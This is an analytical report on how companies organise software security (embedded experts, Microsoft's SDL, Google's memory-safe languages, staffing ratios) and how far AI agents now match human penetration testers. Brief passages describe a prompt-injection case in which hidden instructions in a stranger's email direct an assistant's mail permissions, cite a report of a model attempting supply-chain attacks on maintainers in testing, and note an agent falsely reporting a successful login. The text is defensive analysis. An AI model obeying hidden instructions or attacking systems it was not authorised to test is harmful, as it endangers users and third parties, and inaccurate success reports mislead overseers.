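An earlier study from the same university, *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security* (Palombo, Ziaie Tabari et al., 2020), came closer to the work of adversarial practitioners. It placed two doctoral students in a software company for a total of a year and a half. The students wrote code and attended meetings, but they also ran penetration tests on the company's software and watched how developers and managers reacted to the results. The reactions varied and were often the opposite of what a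 security researcher would expect.

Both studies recommend that security experts work side by side with developers, which Palombo and colleagues call co-creation. However, the studies may not be independent. *Co-Creation in Secure Software Development*, which appears to come from the same project, describes two years of observation at one company and attributes the co-creation idea to the first year. If the second year is the study by Tuladhar and colleagues, the support for embedding security experts comes from a single company that changed over time.

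### Flaws that the team knew about

The team with the resident expert was much slower to deal with known flaws than the team that outsiders had tested.

| | Outside testers and a workshop | Security-trained engineer on the team |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 15 |
| Progress on them | About 43 fixed within two months of the workshop | 8 approved for work, of which 6 scheduled |
| Lasting habits | A few general reminders in one group | More input checks; regular meetings to score risks |
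| Designs changed | None reported | 1 shelved |
| Person responsible afterwards | Nobody | The same engineer |

Urgent customer requests then delayed two of the six scheduled tickets. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the second team was much smaller and some of its flaws were built into systems customers already used. But the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that a colleague's findings automatically get more attention than a consultant's.

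One likely reason is that managers in the first company had a list of 56 flaws from a firm they had paid, and wanted to reduce that number so that they could defend the product internally. In the second company, security work competed with features for limited time in each planning cycle. The flaws needed a lot of research to fix, so they took time that the team could have spent on several smaller features. After scheduling a few of them, the lead engineer said it was time to include "some real tickets".

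It might therefore help if an embedded expert produced a countable list of problems to fix, or had an outside tester produce one. But a team with a target will fix what is on the list and then stop, as the first team did.

Security tools met similar resistance. Management asked the second team to install a scanner that checks for outdated components with known flaws. One engineer expected it to find many of them. The scanner blocked people from merging their code, so the team switched it off by default and wrote a ticket to deal with the findings later. An expert with enough standing could perhaps have kept it on for the most serious flaws, but the study doesn't report anyone trying this.

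Palombo and colleagues found that people at the company they studied had intentionally introduced or overlooked some vulnerabilities because they had to balance the interests of many parties. A poster on the project, *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company* (Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues, 2019), lists some of the justifications. One was that fixing every security problem costs too much, which is often true. Another was that attackers are unlikely to discover flaws that have been in an application for many years. This is much less convincing, since attackers may not have looked yet, and a company doesn't always notice when they succeed.

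More security knowledge wouldn't have prevented these decisions. An expert on the team could make the people deciding more honest about the risk by showing them what an attacker could do with the flaw, but somebody would still have to decide whether to spend the money.

Keeping experts in a separate team also has drawbacks. *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (Arora, Larios Vargas and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which separating security from development delayed fixes. In *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps*, Rajapakse, Zahedi and Babar (2022) analysed 48 recorded talks and discussions by practitioners. They report that a security team commonly tests the product with its own tools, then sends developers the results late in the process by email or ticket. Developers typically resist this, and unclear roles and ownership make the problem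 worse. Speakers often have a method or product to promote, so their talks are better evidence that the problem exists than that any particular solution works.

### Teaching people to think about attackers

If developers could learn to write good threat models in a few hours, a company would have less need for a resident expert. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues tested such training at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. They taught 25 staff a method called Center of Gravity in a one-hour class, and each person then spent an hour applying it to their own job (*The Battle for New York*, 2018).

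In this method, the user starts with what the organisation wants to achieve and identifies the one asset on which everything else depends. They list what that asset does, what it needs to do it, and what could make each of those things fail. They then identify the attackers who could cause the failure and what those attackers would need. Finally, they plan defences that block the attacker or remove the weakness.

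For the email assistant, the central asset might be its permission to read and send mail. One requirement is that only the user can direct how the assistant uses that permission. A stranger needs only the user's address to break this requirement with a hidden instruction. The team could then separate reading from sending. However, the method works only if somebody writes down the requirement, and a developer who takes it for granted will probably leave it out. The method organises the questions an attacker would ask, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone on the team will think of the right one.

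The staff in New York proposed 147 defensive measures, 64% of which the organisation hadn't already put in place, and colleagues began implementing some within a week. Thirty days after the training, 20 of the 25 said they regularly used the method. Over 120 days, the new measures blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from hijacking five privileged accounts, and led to fixes for three vulnerabilities in public web servers.

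This is an impressive result for about two hours of training per person, but nobody knows what would have happened without it. Other defences might have stopped many of the 541 attempts, and a different method, or two uninterrupted hours to think about attackers, might have worked as well. Stevens and colleagues couldn't run a comparison because the staff had to keep defending the city.

The participants were also security engineers, analysts, support staff and IT leaders rather than product developers, according to TechBeacon. They spent their working days on defence, and their organisation was prepared to act on their plans. The dashboard team had far more training, in a three-day workshop, but then went back to building features. Training seems to last when people can use it in their existing jobs, which is also how Tuladhar and colleagues explain the change in their team.

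Charles Weir and colleagues have tried to address the problem of priorities more directly. In their workshops, developers identify threats to their own product and then work out how to present the security improvements to the product managers who decide what gets built. This focus is sensible because the teams described above often knew about a flaw but had no time to fix it. It also makes the workshops a serious alternative for a small developer with no security staff, although a team can propose fixes only for the threats it thinks of.

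### Champions, embedded experts and outside testers

A champion is the cheapest way to give a team somebody who feels responsible for security. Compass Security (2022), a firm that sells penetration tests, reports a trend towards champions who act as the team's point of contact and arrange tests with outside suppliers. A champion would have filled one of the gaps in the dashboard team, where nobody could say who was responsible for security. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, compared two organisations and concluded that meaningful security work needs something to drive it, such as a security group.

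But the field studies don't show that an ordinary champion would achieve what the security-trained engineer did. He had a significant background in security before he took on the role, and could write working attacks. A developer who has taken a two-day course may be able to arrange a penetration test but not to spot the flaw in a plan for a new feature.

The other weakness is a lack of time. Feature work filled most of the security-trained engineer's schedule, and he had previously been unable to develop some of the attacks that later persuaded people. A company that appoints champions without reducing their other work is relying on them to do security work after hours.

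A dedicated expert has that time, but companies can't put one on every team. The team Tuladhar and colleagues studied had one security-trained engineer among five. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 developers would need 200. One respondent to Braz and Bacchelli's survey thought most smaller companies couldn't afford dedicated experts, and that expecting every developer to become competent in security was unrealistic. The respondent preferred better tools and libraries that give developers fewer chances to make mistakes.

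An AI company could instead place its few adversarial practitioners on the teams that make the most dangerous design decisions. The team that decides what an agent may read, send or run probably needs a practitioner more than the team that designs the settings page does. The other teams could have security champions who call a practitioner in when needed, although a champion with the same blind spots as the rest of the team won't always know when that is.

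Outside testers have the advantage that their employers and colleagues don't depend on the product's launch. They also don't need to attend planning meetings. In the dashboard study, they found many serious flaws in two months, and the team fixed nearly all of them. But developers who keep their old habits will keep introducing the same kinds of flaws between tests.

### Whether embedded experts stop seeing the flaws

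The field studies weren't designed to test whether an embedded expert comes to share the team's assumptions, and the little evidence they contain is mixed.

The security-trained engineer still objected to an unsafe design after well over a year with the team. His main difficulty was knowing too little about the product, rather than having absorbed its assumptions. However, the student, a newcomer, discovered that the company reused one pair of keys for all its customers. The security-trained engineer then investigated and found a second case, so he could evidently recognise the problem but had not looked for it until the newcomer found the first.

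That could be because he had grown used to the product, or because he was too busy building features. Someone new to the product helped in either case, but a busy expert needs more time, while one who has stopped noticing the flaws needs to move to another team.

Embedded experts may adopt their team's priorities more often than its beliefs. The dashboard team knew they should change how they handled security, yet defended the structure that stopped them. An expert in the same position could see that the email assistant is unsafe but decide not to raise it again because the launch is in a week and the last three objections changed nothing. Since nobody reports the flaw, the company can't tell whether the expert missed it or chose not to mention it.

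A drop in reported flaws could mean that the product has improved or that the expert has got worse at seeing what is wrong with it. Suppose the expert on the email assistant's team reports 12 serious flaws in the first year and five in the second. The company could ask an equally skilled newcomer to examine the product independently. If the newcomer also finds about five, the product has probably improved. If the newcomer finds 12, and the expert hadn't reported most of them, the expert has stopped seeing flaws or stopped reporting them. Asking the expert privately which of those flaws were already familiar would help show whether the expert had seen them.

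### Staying close without losing independence

The company in Tuladhar and colleagues' study partly solved this problem by having its security-trained engineer belong to both his product team and the virtual security team. He learned how the product worked by being on its team, and his membership of the security team made his objections legitimate. But he still depended on the product team's leaders to approve and schedule the fixes. Practitioners in Rajapakse and colleagues' sources also recommend "hybrid" teams of developers and security staff, and the same question of who has the final say applies to them.

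For an embedded expert to be independent, a manager outside the team should set the expert's pay and hear any objection the team overrules. It also helps if someone else gives final approval to designs the expert helped create. The student researchers joined in the daily work but had much of this independence, because their academic careers didn't depend on the product. A company can't copy that arrangement exactly, though METR's assessors at Anthropic come fairly close.

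Companies can rotate experts too soon, though rotation is often suggested as a way to keep them fresh. After 18 months, the security-trained engineer was still learning details that his solutions depended on. If the company had moved him to another product every year, he would have spent most of his time as a beginner. Leaving the expert in place for two or three years and bringing in a newcomer for a few weeks each year might work better.

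The consultancy Xebia proposes pairing outside penetration testers with members of the product team during the test. Normally the testers have to work out how the product should behave, and the developers later have to work out what the testers' report means. Working in pairs could save time on both, and the developers would see how an attacker approaches their code. Xebia gives no measurements of the effect.

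Pairing could also weaken the test, because a developer who explains how the email assistant is meant to work may pass on the assumption that an email is only text to summarise. To avoid this, the testers could spend the first few days alone with the product, as an attacker would, and write down what they tried. They could then sit with the embedded expert and the developers for the rest of the test. If they found a serious flaw in those first days that the expert had missed, that would suggest the expert needs more time or a change of team.

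## Company records of vulnerabilities before and after security changes

Microsoft and Google have each published vulnerability counts from before and after they changed how thousands of developers work, whereas field studies follow one or two teams closely. The counts come closer than interviews to measuring whether products became safer, but each company changed several things at once and counted its own vulnerabilities.

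### What Microsoft required of its product teams

In early 2002, Microsoft began running "security pushes", in which product teams concentrated for a while on threat models, code reviews and security tests. It later spread this work across the whole of development, made it mandatory for most products and named it the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe what a team has to do:

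- While planning a product, the team asks the company's central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy".

- While designing it, the team writes a threat model for each component and documents the attack surface, which is all the places where an attacker could reach the software.

- While coding, the team runs automated scanners, reviews the code and uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it fails.

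- Once the product has all its functions, the team reviews and tests it again, including any old code from earlier versions.

- Two to six months before completion, the central security team carries out a Final Security Review.

The adviser stays with the product from the first plans until release, reviews those plans, and warns the team's managers if the security work is falling behind. Advisers help a team solve its own problems rather than solving them for it, so a small central group can serve a very large company. This is less than embedding an expert in the team, because the adviser belongs to the central group and may never attack anything. But an adviser would be involved early enough to question a design like the email assistant's.

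Lipner and Howard preferred employees to consultants for this work, because product teams need to talk to the security team often and trust it with sensitive information.

For the final review, the central team questions the developers and checks whether newly reported flaws in similar software also affect the product. Major releases also get a penetration test. The reviewers recheck every bug that was first recorded as a security problem and later reclassified as harmless. This check is sensible because a developer with a deadline has a reason to reclassify bugs.

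If the penetration test finds many flaws, Lipner and Howard want the team to fix them and also revisit the earlier work that should have caught them. They say that penetration testing "is not the way to achieve security", and that the central team considers threat modelling the most valuable part of the process. This is the staff's opinion, and bug counts can't easily confirm it because they don't include the flaws that a good threat model prevents.

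### Serious flaws in two versions of Windows

Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of this process. Microsoft issued nine security bulletins rated critical or important for it in its first 320 days, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days. Each bulletin announces a fix for one or more vulnerabilities. If the two products had been equally flawed and the bulletins independent of each other, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 comparisons.

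However, *Windows Server 2003 security questioned* (Rossi, 2004) reports that Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, counted 28 and 15 alerts for the same periods. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Wilcox thought Microsoft had exaggerated the improvement because it had changed how it classified alerts. In *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), Microsoft replied to similar criticism that it had re-rated the old bulletins on the new scale. That is the right way to handle a change of scale, but Microsoft re-rated its own bulletins, and Rossi doesn't specify which alerts Wilcox included.

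Two more comparisons of the same products came out in 2005. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gives the figures from Lipner and Howard's paper for the first year after release. *Counting Vulnerabilities* (2005) quotes a New York Times report with Microsoft's figures for two and a half years.

| Count | Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
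| Serious bulletins in 320 days, according to Microsoft | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Alerts in 320 days, according to Wilcox | 28 | 15 | 46% |
| Serious bulletins in the first year, according to Lipner and Howard | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| All bulletins in about two and a half years, according to Microsoft | 69 | 41 | 41% |

These figures don't fit together very well. Microsoft had issued nine serious bulletins after 320 days, so it would have needed to issue 15 more in the last 45 days to reach 24 after a year. In a later interview, Microsoft (2005) described a similar first-year improvement as 63% fewer serious "vulnerabilities", so the first-year figures may count individual flaws, several of which can share a bulletin.

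All four comparisons favour the newer product, so it probably did have fewer serious flaws that people found. But the SDL was not the only possible reason, and it was itself a bundle of changes:

- *Code and settings.* The final review led Microsoft to change which features Windows Server 2003 switched on by default. A flaw in a feature that is switched off is much less useful to an attacker, so the number of serious bulletins could fall even if the code were no better. In Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), Lipner credits the improvement in the company's newer products to a combination of more secure code and a smaller attack surface.

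- *Money and tools.* Microsoft spent more than $200 million training more than 13,000 Windows employees, or roughly $15,000 each, according to its article *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"*. It also improved its compilers and scanners.

- *Attention from attackers.* People find more flaws in products they want to attack. When Microsoft later published good figures for Windows Vista, one critic told SC Magazine that he knew of no businesses running it, which left malware writers with no reason to target it. For Windows Server 2003 the bias could go either way, because more people may have been hunting for flaws in 2003 than in 2000.

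- *Counting rules.* The result depends on whether someone counts bulletins or flaws, and on who rates them. All the counts leave out flaws that nobody has reported.

Microsoft's other early examples compare the same product before and after an update. SQL Server 2000 had 13 security bulletins in the 15 months before a major update that followed a security push, and three in the 15 months after it. Exchange 2000 had seven in the 21 months before its update and one in the 21 months after. Less of the code changed than between two versions of Windows, so these comparisons better isolate the effect of the security work. But if Microsoft chose these products because they had recently had unusually many bulletins, the counts would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

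### How the choice of comparison changes the result

The reduction in vulnerabilities from Windows XP to Windows Vista depends on how the two are compared. According to Microsoft's *Vista Vulnerability report published for Year 1*, the company fixed 36 vulnerabilities in Vista's first year, 45% fewer than the 65 it fixed in XP's first year. Customers objected that XP had come out in 2001 and that most people by then used a 2004 update, Service Pack 2, with much better security. Jeff Jones, the Microsoft director behind the figures, then compared Vista with the updated XP for 2007 alone. He counted 45 fixes for Vista, 20% fewer than the 56 for XP, as Computerworld reports in *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count*.

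Neither comparison is quite fair. By 2007, people had been finding and fixing flaws in XP for years, which should have left fewer to find and so favoured XP. The first-year comparison avoids that problem, but attackers in 2007 had different tools from attackers in 2002, and perhaps different targets.

Microsoft's staff didn't agree on the size of the gap. In *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture*, Howard (2008) wrote that Vista was on track for about 50% fewer vulnerabilities than the updated XP. He admitted that people dispute the value of vulnerability counts but called them "the only concrete metric we have". Jones was more careful and said his figures were not an analysis of the systems' security.

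### Why these counts can't isolate the adviser

The Windows Server 2003 record is weak evidence for involving security experts early, because the first security push came when the product had already reached its final testing phase. Lipner and Howard call this timing a historical accident. The final review came even later, so the drop in serious bulletins can't be credited to an adviser who had followed the product since its first planning meeting.

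The first products to go through the complete SDL, including Visual Studio 2005 and SQL Server 2005, came out in November 2005. Even a perfect count of their vulnerabilities wouldn't separate the adviser's effect from the effects of the training, the scanners and the final review, because every team received all four. Microsoft could have measured the adviser's effect by giving advisers to some teams before others, but there is no sign that it did.

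The record supports a central security team with the authority to review products before release. Microsoft's product teams had to do the security work, and senior managers received reports on it. Howard thinks a large software company makes big changes only "when the boss says you have to do so". The weapons programmes that left known flaws open had no comparable rule for many years, so the SDL's authority may have mattered as much as the security team's advice.

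### Google's case for safe defaults

Switching off rarely used features is a safe default for customers. Google has applied the same idea to its own programmers.

Kern (2024), in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, argues that responsibility for preventing common flaws should lie with programming languages, libraries and the platform that runs the software, not with each developer. A later Google article, *Safe Coding* (2025), explains why. Many dangerous flaws arise because widely used code is safe only under a condition that the developer has to remember. For example, reading item 12 from a list is safe only if the list has at least 12 items, and building a database command out of text is safe only if the text comes from a trusted source.

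Suppose a product relies on such conditions in 10,000 places, and its developers get 99.9% of them right, leaving ten flaws. Training that halves their error rate would leave five, and the number would rise again as the product grows. A language that checks the condition every time prevents all flaws of that kind, however tired or inexperienced the developers are. Such a language is a natural way to address the blind spots found in the puzzle experiments.

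Google's best evidence comes from Android, its operating system for phones. Memory-safety vulnerabilities, which type-safe languages ruled out in the programming contests, are common in C and C++. Google began writing new parts of Android in safer languages, including Rust, which prevents most such errors, but left most of the old code in place. This approach still works well because people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so prevention does the most good in new code.

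Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same period, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) of Google reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025 for the first time. He published this in November but expected little change by the end of the year.

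A share can also fall because other flaws become more common. If the 223 flaws in 2019 were 76% of Android's total, it had about 70 other vulnerabilities that year. If just under 50 were 24% in 2024, it had nearly 160 others. Other vulnerabilities therefore increased, unless the 2024 count was much closer to 20 than to 50. The increase may only reflect more code or more people looking for flaws. The calculation is also rough, because the older shares come from a short news item. Still, the fall from 223 to under 50 is better evidence than the falling share, though it covers only one class of flaw.

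Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust in Android, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One flaw is very little to base a rate on, but even if Google had found five or six, the rate would still be roughly 900 times lower. A more serious problem with the comparison is that people have had longer to search the older code. However, they would have to find about 5,000 flaws in the Rust code to close the gap, and Rust rules out most of these errors by design.

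The safer language also seems to save time. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and developers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, which partly answers the objection to the programming contests that careful people may choose safer languages. Developers could still have used Rust for easier tasks. But if even part of the saving is real, it gives a safer language a strong advantage over an embedded expert, who takes up developers' time.

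### What a safe default leaves open

A safe default works when someone can state in advance a condition that applies to every program and that a machine can check. A compiler can check that a program stays within its own memory, but not whether a person or program should have a particular permission, because that depends on what the product is for and who might want to abuse it.

Suppose an AI company lets its support staff read a user's conversations whenever that user has an open complaint. If staff can also open complaints on a user's behalf, a dishonest employee can open one for an ex-partner and read that person's conversations. Rewriting the system in Rust wouldn't help, and a scanner would find no error, because the access rules work as specified. To find the flaw, somebody has to ask what an employee could do with both permissions.

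Once someone who thinks like an attacker has asked a question, the company can often turn the answer into a new default, such as requiring the user to confirm a complaint before anybody gets access. Companies therefore still need such people, but safe defaults let one of them protect many products. Microsoft used reported flaws similarly, sometimes updating its scanners to catch the next flaw of the same kind.

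Defaults also have exceptions, such as the roughly 4% of Android's Rust code in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the language's checks. A few experts can watch these sections much more easily than all of the code. The one flaw Google found was in unsafe code. Google caught it before public release, and another default, which surrounds certain blocks of memory with inaccessible regions, would have made an attack crash the program instead of succeeding. Google is nevertheless writing new training for developers who need to use unsafe code.

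### How many security staff companies employ

Microsoft and Google are unusual companies, but the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a regular survey of corporate software security programmes, covers a wider range. Synopsys reports that the fifteenth edition covers 121 organisations, which together have 11,100 security professionals, 270,000 developers and about 96,000 applications.

That works out at one security professional for every 24 developers. At this ratio, a company with 1,000 developers would have about 41 security professionals, compared with the 200 it would need to match the team in the field study. Each professional also covers nearly nine applications, which leaves about four and a half hours a week for each application if they do nothing else. Many do other work, since the total presumably includes managers, trainers and people who build security features, and may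 also include security champions.

Firms also vary widely around the average. An earlier edition, with 78 firms, counted only members of each firm's central software security group. The groups ranged in size from 0.03% to 16.7% of the firm's number of developers. The median group had six people, enough to review only the most important designs.

Black Duck, the security company that now publishes the BSIMM survey, reports that 13 of the 15 highest-scoring firms in the eleventh edition had a group of security champions, with an average of 269 people. The BSIMM score reflects which security activities a firm carries out, not how many vulnerabilities its products have. Large firms with generous budgets are likely to carry out more of these activities and to have more champions.

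Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* describes its model as descriptive, not prescriptive, and the staffing figures should be read the same way. If companies hire security staff after a damaging attack, the firms with the most staff may also have had the most attacks, even if every one of those hires was useful. An AI developer can use the figures to check whether its security team is unusually small, but not whether one expert per 24 developers is enough, because nobody has compared staffing with the number of serious flaws while accounting for what each company has to protect.

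### Where AI developers have safe defaults and where they don't

An AI developer runs a lot of ordinary software around its models, and most of the usual safe defaults apply to it.

| Risk | Safe default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in code that opens users' files | A memory-safe language | Unsafe sections and design flaws |
| Text from a web form that runs as a database command | A library that keeps commands and text apart | Permitted commands that a user can abuse |
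| A test environment that can reach the internet | Blocking all outgoing traffic | Tests that need internet access |
| An agent with more permissions than it needs | No permissions until somebody grants them | Harmful combinations of permissions that the task does need |
| Hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads | None that is complete | Attacks on any agent that must act on what it reads |

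A company should probably adopt the first three before it puts adversarial experts on its product teams. Experts would find many of the same flaws, but they would have to keep finding them as developers wrote new code.

The last row is different because no compiler or other existing method can enforce its condition, which is that a language model will treat a stranger's text only as material to summarise. Of the AI defences described earlier, limits on what the assistant can do come closest to a safe default, but somebody still has to decide which actions to forbid.

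Adversarial practitioners are therefore most useful to an AI developer in the last two rows, which safe defaults don't cover. A practitioner who discovers that the assistant leaks mail through calendar invitations has found a vulnerability that no platform yet prevents, and can help turn the fix into a rule for all of the company's agents.

An AI company could also produce a better record than Microsoft did. If it has 20 product teams, it could randomly choose ten to have an adversarial practitioner from the first planning meeting, and give the other ten only the usual central review. The same outside testers could then attack all 20 products, without knowing which teams had a practitioner, and rate every flaw on a single scale.

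## Whether AI systems can replace human attackers on the team

Putting an adversarial practitioner on each of ten product teams would cost about $3.5 million a year, at the lowest salary OpenAI advertises for attacking its agent products. People who favour automation think a company could get most of the benefit for much less. AI systems now find vulnerabilities cheaply and can repeat the search whenever a developer changes the code. Every team could then have its own AI attacker, including the ten-person firm that builds the email assistant and can't afford to hire an expert.

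Lin, Jones and colleagues argue in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) that human penetration testing is expensive and impossible to do continuously. An automated attacker also has no personal ties to the team and no stake in the launch, so some of Johnston's objections to insiders don't apply to it.

### Ten professionals and several AI agents

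Lin and colleagues compared ten professional testers with AI agents on the computer science networks of a large university, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. They paid each tester $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. The AI agents included ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, in which one model supervises a group of others. One version used models from several companies, and the other used only GPT-5. Each valid flaw earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit.

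| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 (100%) | 111 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 95 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 (97%) | 61 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 (55%) | 53 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 39 |

The version of ARTEMIS with several models outscored nine of the ten professionals, but ARTEMIS raised many more false alarms than they did. The professionals submitted 71 reports in total, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page.

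The study's abstract compares $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. In the $18 version, 55% of reports were valid, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only model fees. A researcher also watched every run in case the agent did damage, and if that person earned $60 an hour, the second-placed version cost about twice as much as a human tester. An AI company would have more to gain from automation than the university, because the lowest salary OpenAI advertises works out at about $167 an hour.

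The ranking is rough, since ten people are too few for a statistical test. The professionals also had much less time than the usual one or two weeks, and the university's IT staff allowed activity they would normally have blocked. More time might have helped the professionals more than ARTEMIS, because the best of them followed up on what they found, while ARTEMIS tended to submit a flaw and move on.

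A company would probably gain more from adding ARTEMIS to a human tester than from replacing the tester with it, because each found flaws the other missed. Eight of the ten professionals found that anyone could take control of a Windows machine through a web page, which ARTEMIS missed because it struggled with graphical interfaces. But ARTEMIS got into an old server that none of the professionals could get into, because they gave up when their browsers refused to load its outdated page.

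The researchers also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that it had missed but people had found. With enough help, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore recognising flaws rather than exploiting them. Recognising flaws is most of what a company wants from an adversarial practitioner.

GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but only two when it ran inside Codex, which stopped work after less than 20 minutes. Lin and colleagues used a comparison with one of the professionals to redesign ARTEMIS. Building a good automated attacker requires someone who understands attacks, but one group can do this for thousands of companies, and the researchers have published ARTEMIS for anyone to use.

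### Simulated networks in 2026

The models in that study date from 2025, and later ones are far better at this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. One network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did better a month later and also completed a second network, Cooling Tower.

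Those two networks were weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two such models had solved it.

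| Simulated network | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
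| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which would pay an average American penetration tester for less than three hours. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI had planted no route, so the models worked one out by forming and testing hypotheses. This casts doubt on the idea that AI finds only familiar kinds of flaws. ARTEMIS had trouble recognising flaws, but that problem may have shrunk a lot in a year.

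However, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists several ways in which Zero Energy was easier than a real network. No security staff were watching for intruders or responding to them. The network was small, with no real users, cloud services or old equipment. AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so a small firm with only the public versions would probably get less help from them.

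Some of these gaps matter less when a company is testing its own product than when it is trying to predict real attacks, because its security staff can let the test run and it can give the model as much access as it likes. A more important gap for a company testing its own product is that the simulation doesn't count false alarms. The model had one goal, to recover a particular administrator's password data, and anyone could check whether it had succeeded, so nobody had to sort through many reports to decide which ones mattered.

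Tests on real systems have had more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study done with OpenAI, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

AISI has also had several leading models search its own systems, and each found something worth fixing. One of the flaws took five steps to exploit, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is some of the best evidence that AI systems can replace human attackers, because companies hire attackers to find weaknesses that look harmless individually but are dangerous in combination.

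### What maintainers did with the reports

Open-source maintainers, who look after freely available software, have received more reports of AI-found flaws than almost anyone. At first, most were junk. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he describes a report about a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. The project stopped paying for reports at the start of 2026.

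That spring, the reports became much better, and the problem for maintainers became having too many findings worth investigating, as Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* describes.

OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of slightly more than 400 vulnerability reports over 12 months, 43 led to a published vulnerability. Some of the 400 came from people working without AI, so these figures don't show the success rate of AI tools alone. The reports that didn't lead to a published vulnerability still took up an expert's time, sometimes more than the real ones, because ruling out an exploit can be harder than confirming one.

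Stenberg says each report to curl takes hours to days to assess, and the better reports take longer. Once he has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. If OpenSSL's reports take one working day each on average, 70 a month would keep more than three people busy full time.

He also finds that the newer flaws tend to be less serious, and that AI is great at finding bugs but weak at understanding security context. Of the three aspects of the security mindset, AI tools now do a lot of the monitoring and investigating but leave much of the evaluating to people. Curl is an unusual case, though, because experts have searched its code for decades and have probably removed most of the serious flaws, while a new AI product hasn't had that attention.

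Anthropic's own figures suggest that its model found more serious flaws elsewhere. As of June 2026, the model had produced 23,019 findings in more than a thousand open-source projects, and the company estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 97, or 6%. Many of the reports were recent, so that share will have been artificially low. Still, the model found flaws far faster than people could check, report and fix them.

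Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools and so has a reason to make rival tools look wasteful. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, sorting them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, before any fixes. A sensible company would start with the worst findings and might never read the rest, but even the 1,000 that the scan rated as high severity would take 500 hours to sort.

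Some of this sorting can happen before a report reaches the developers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. GitHub now also requires outsiders who report flaws in its own products to include a working demonstration, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

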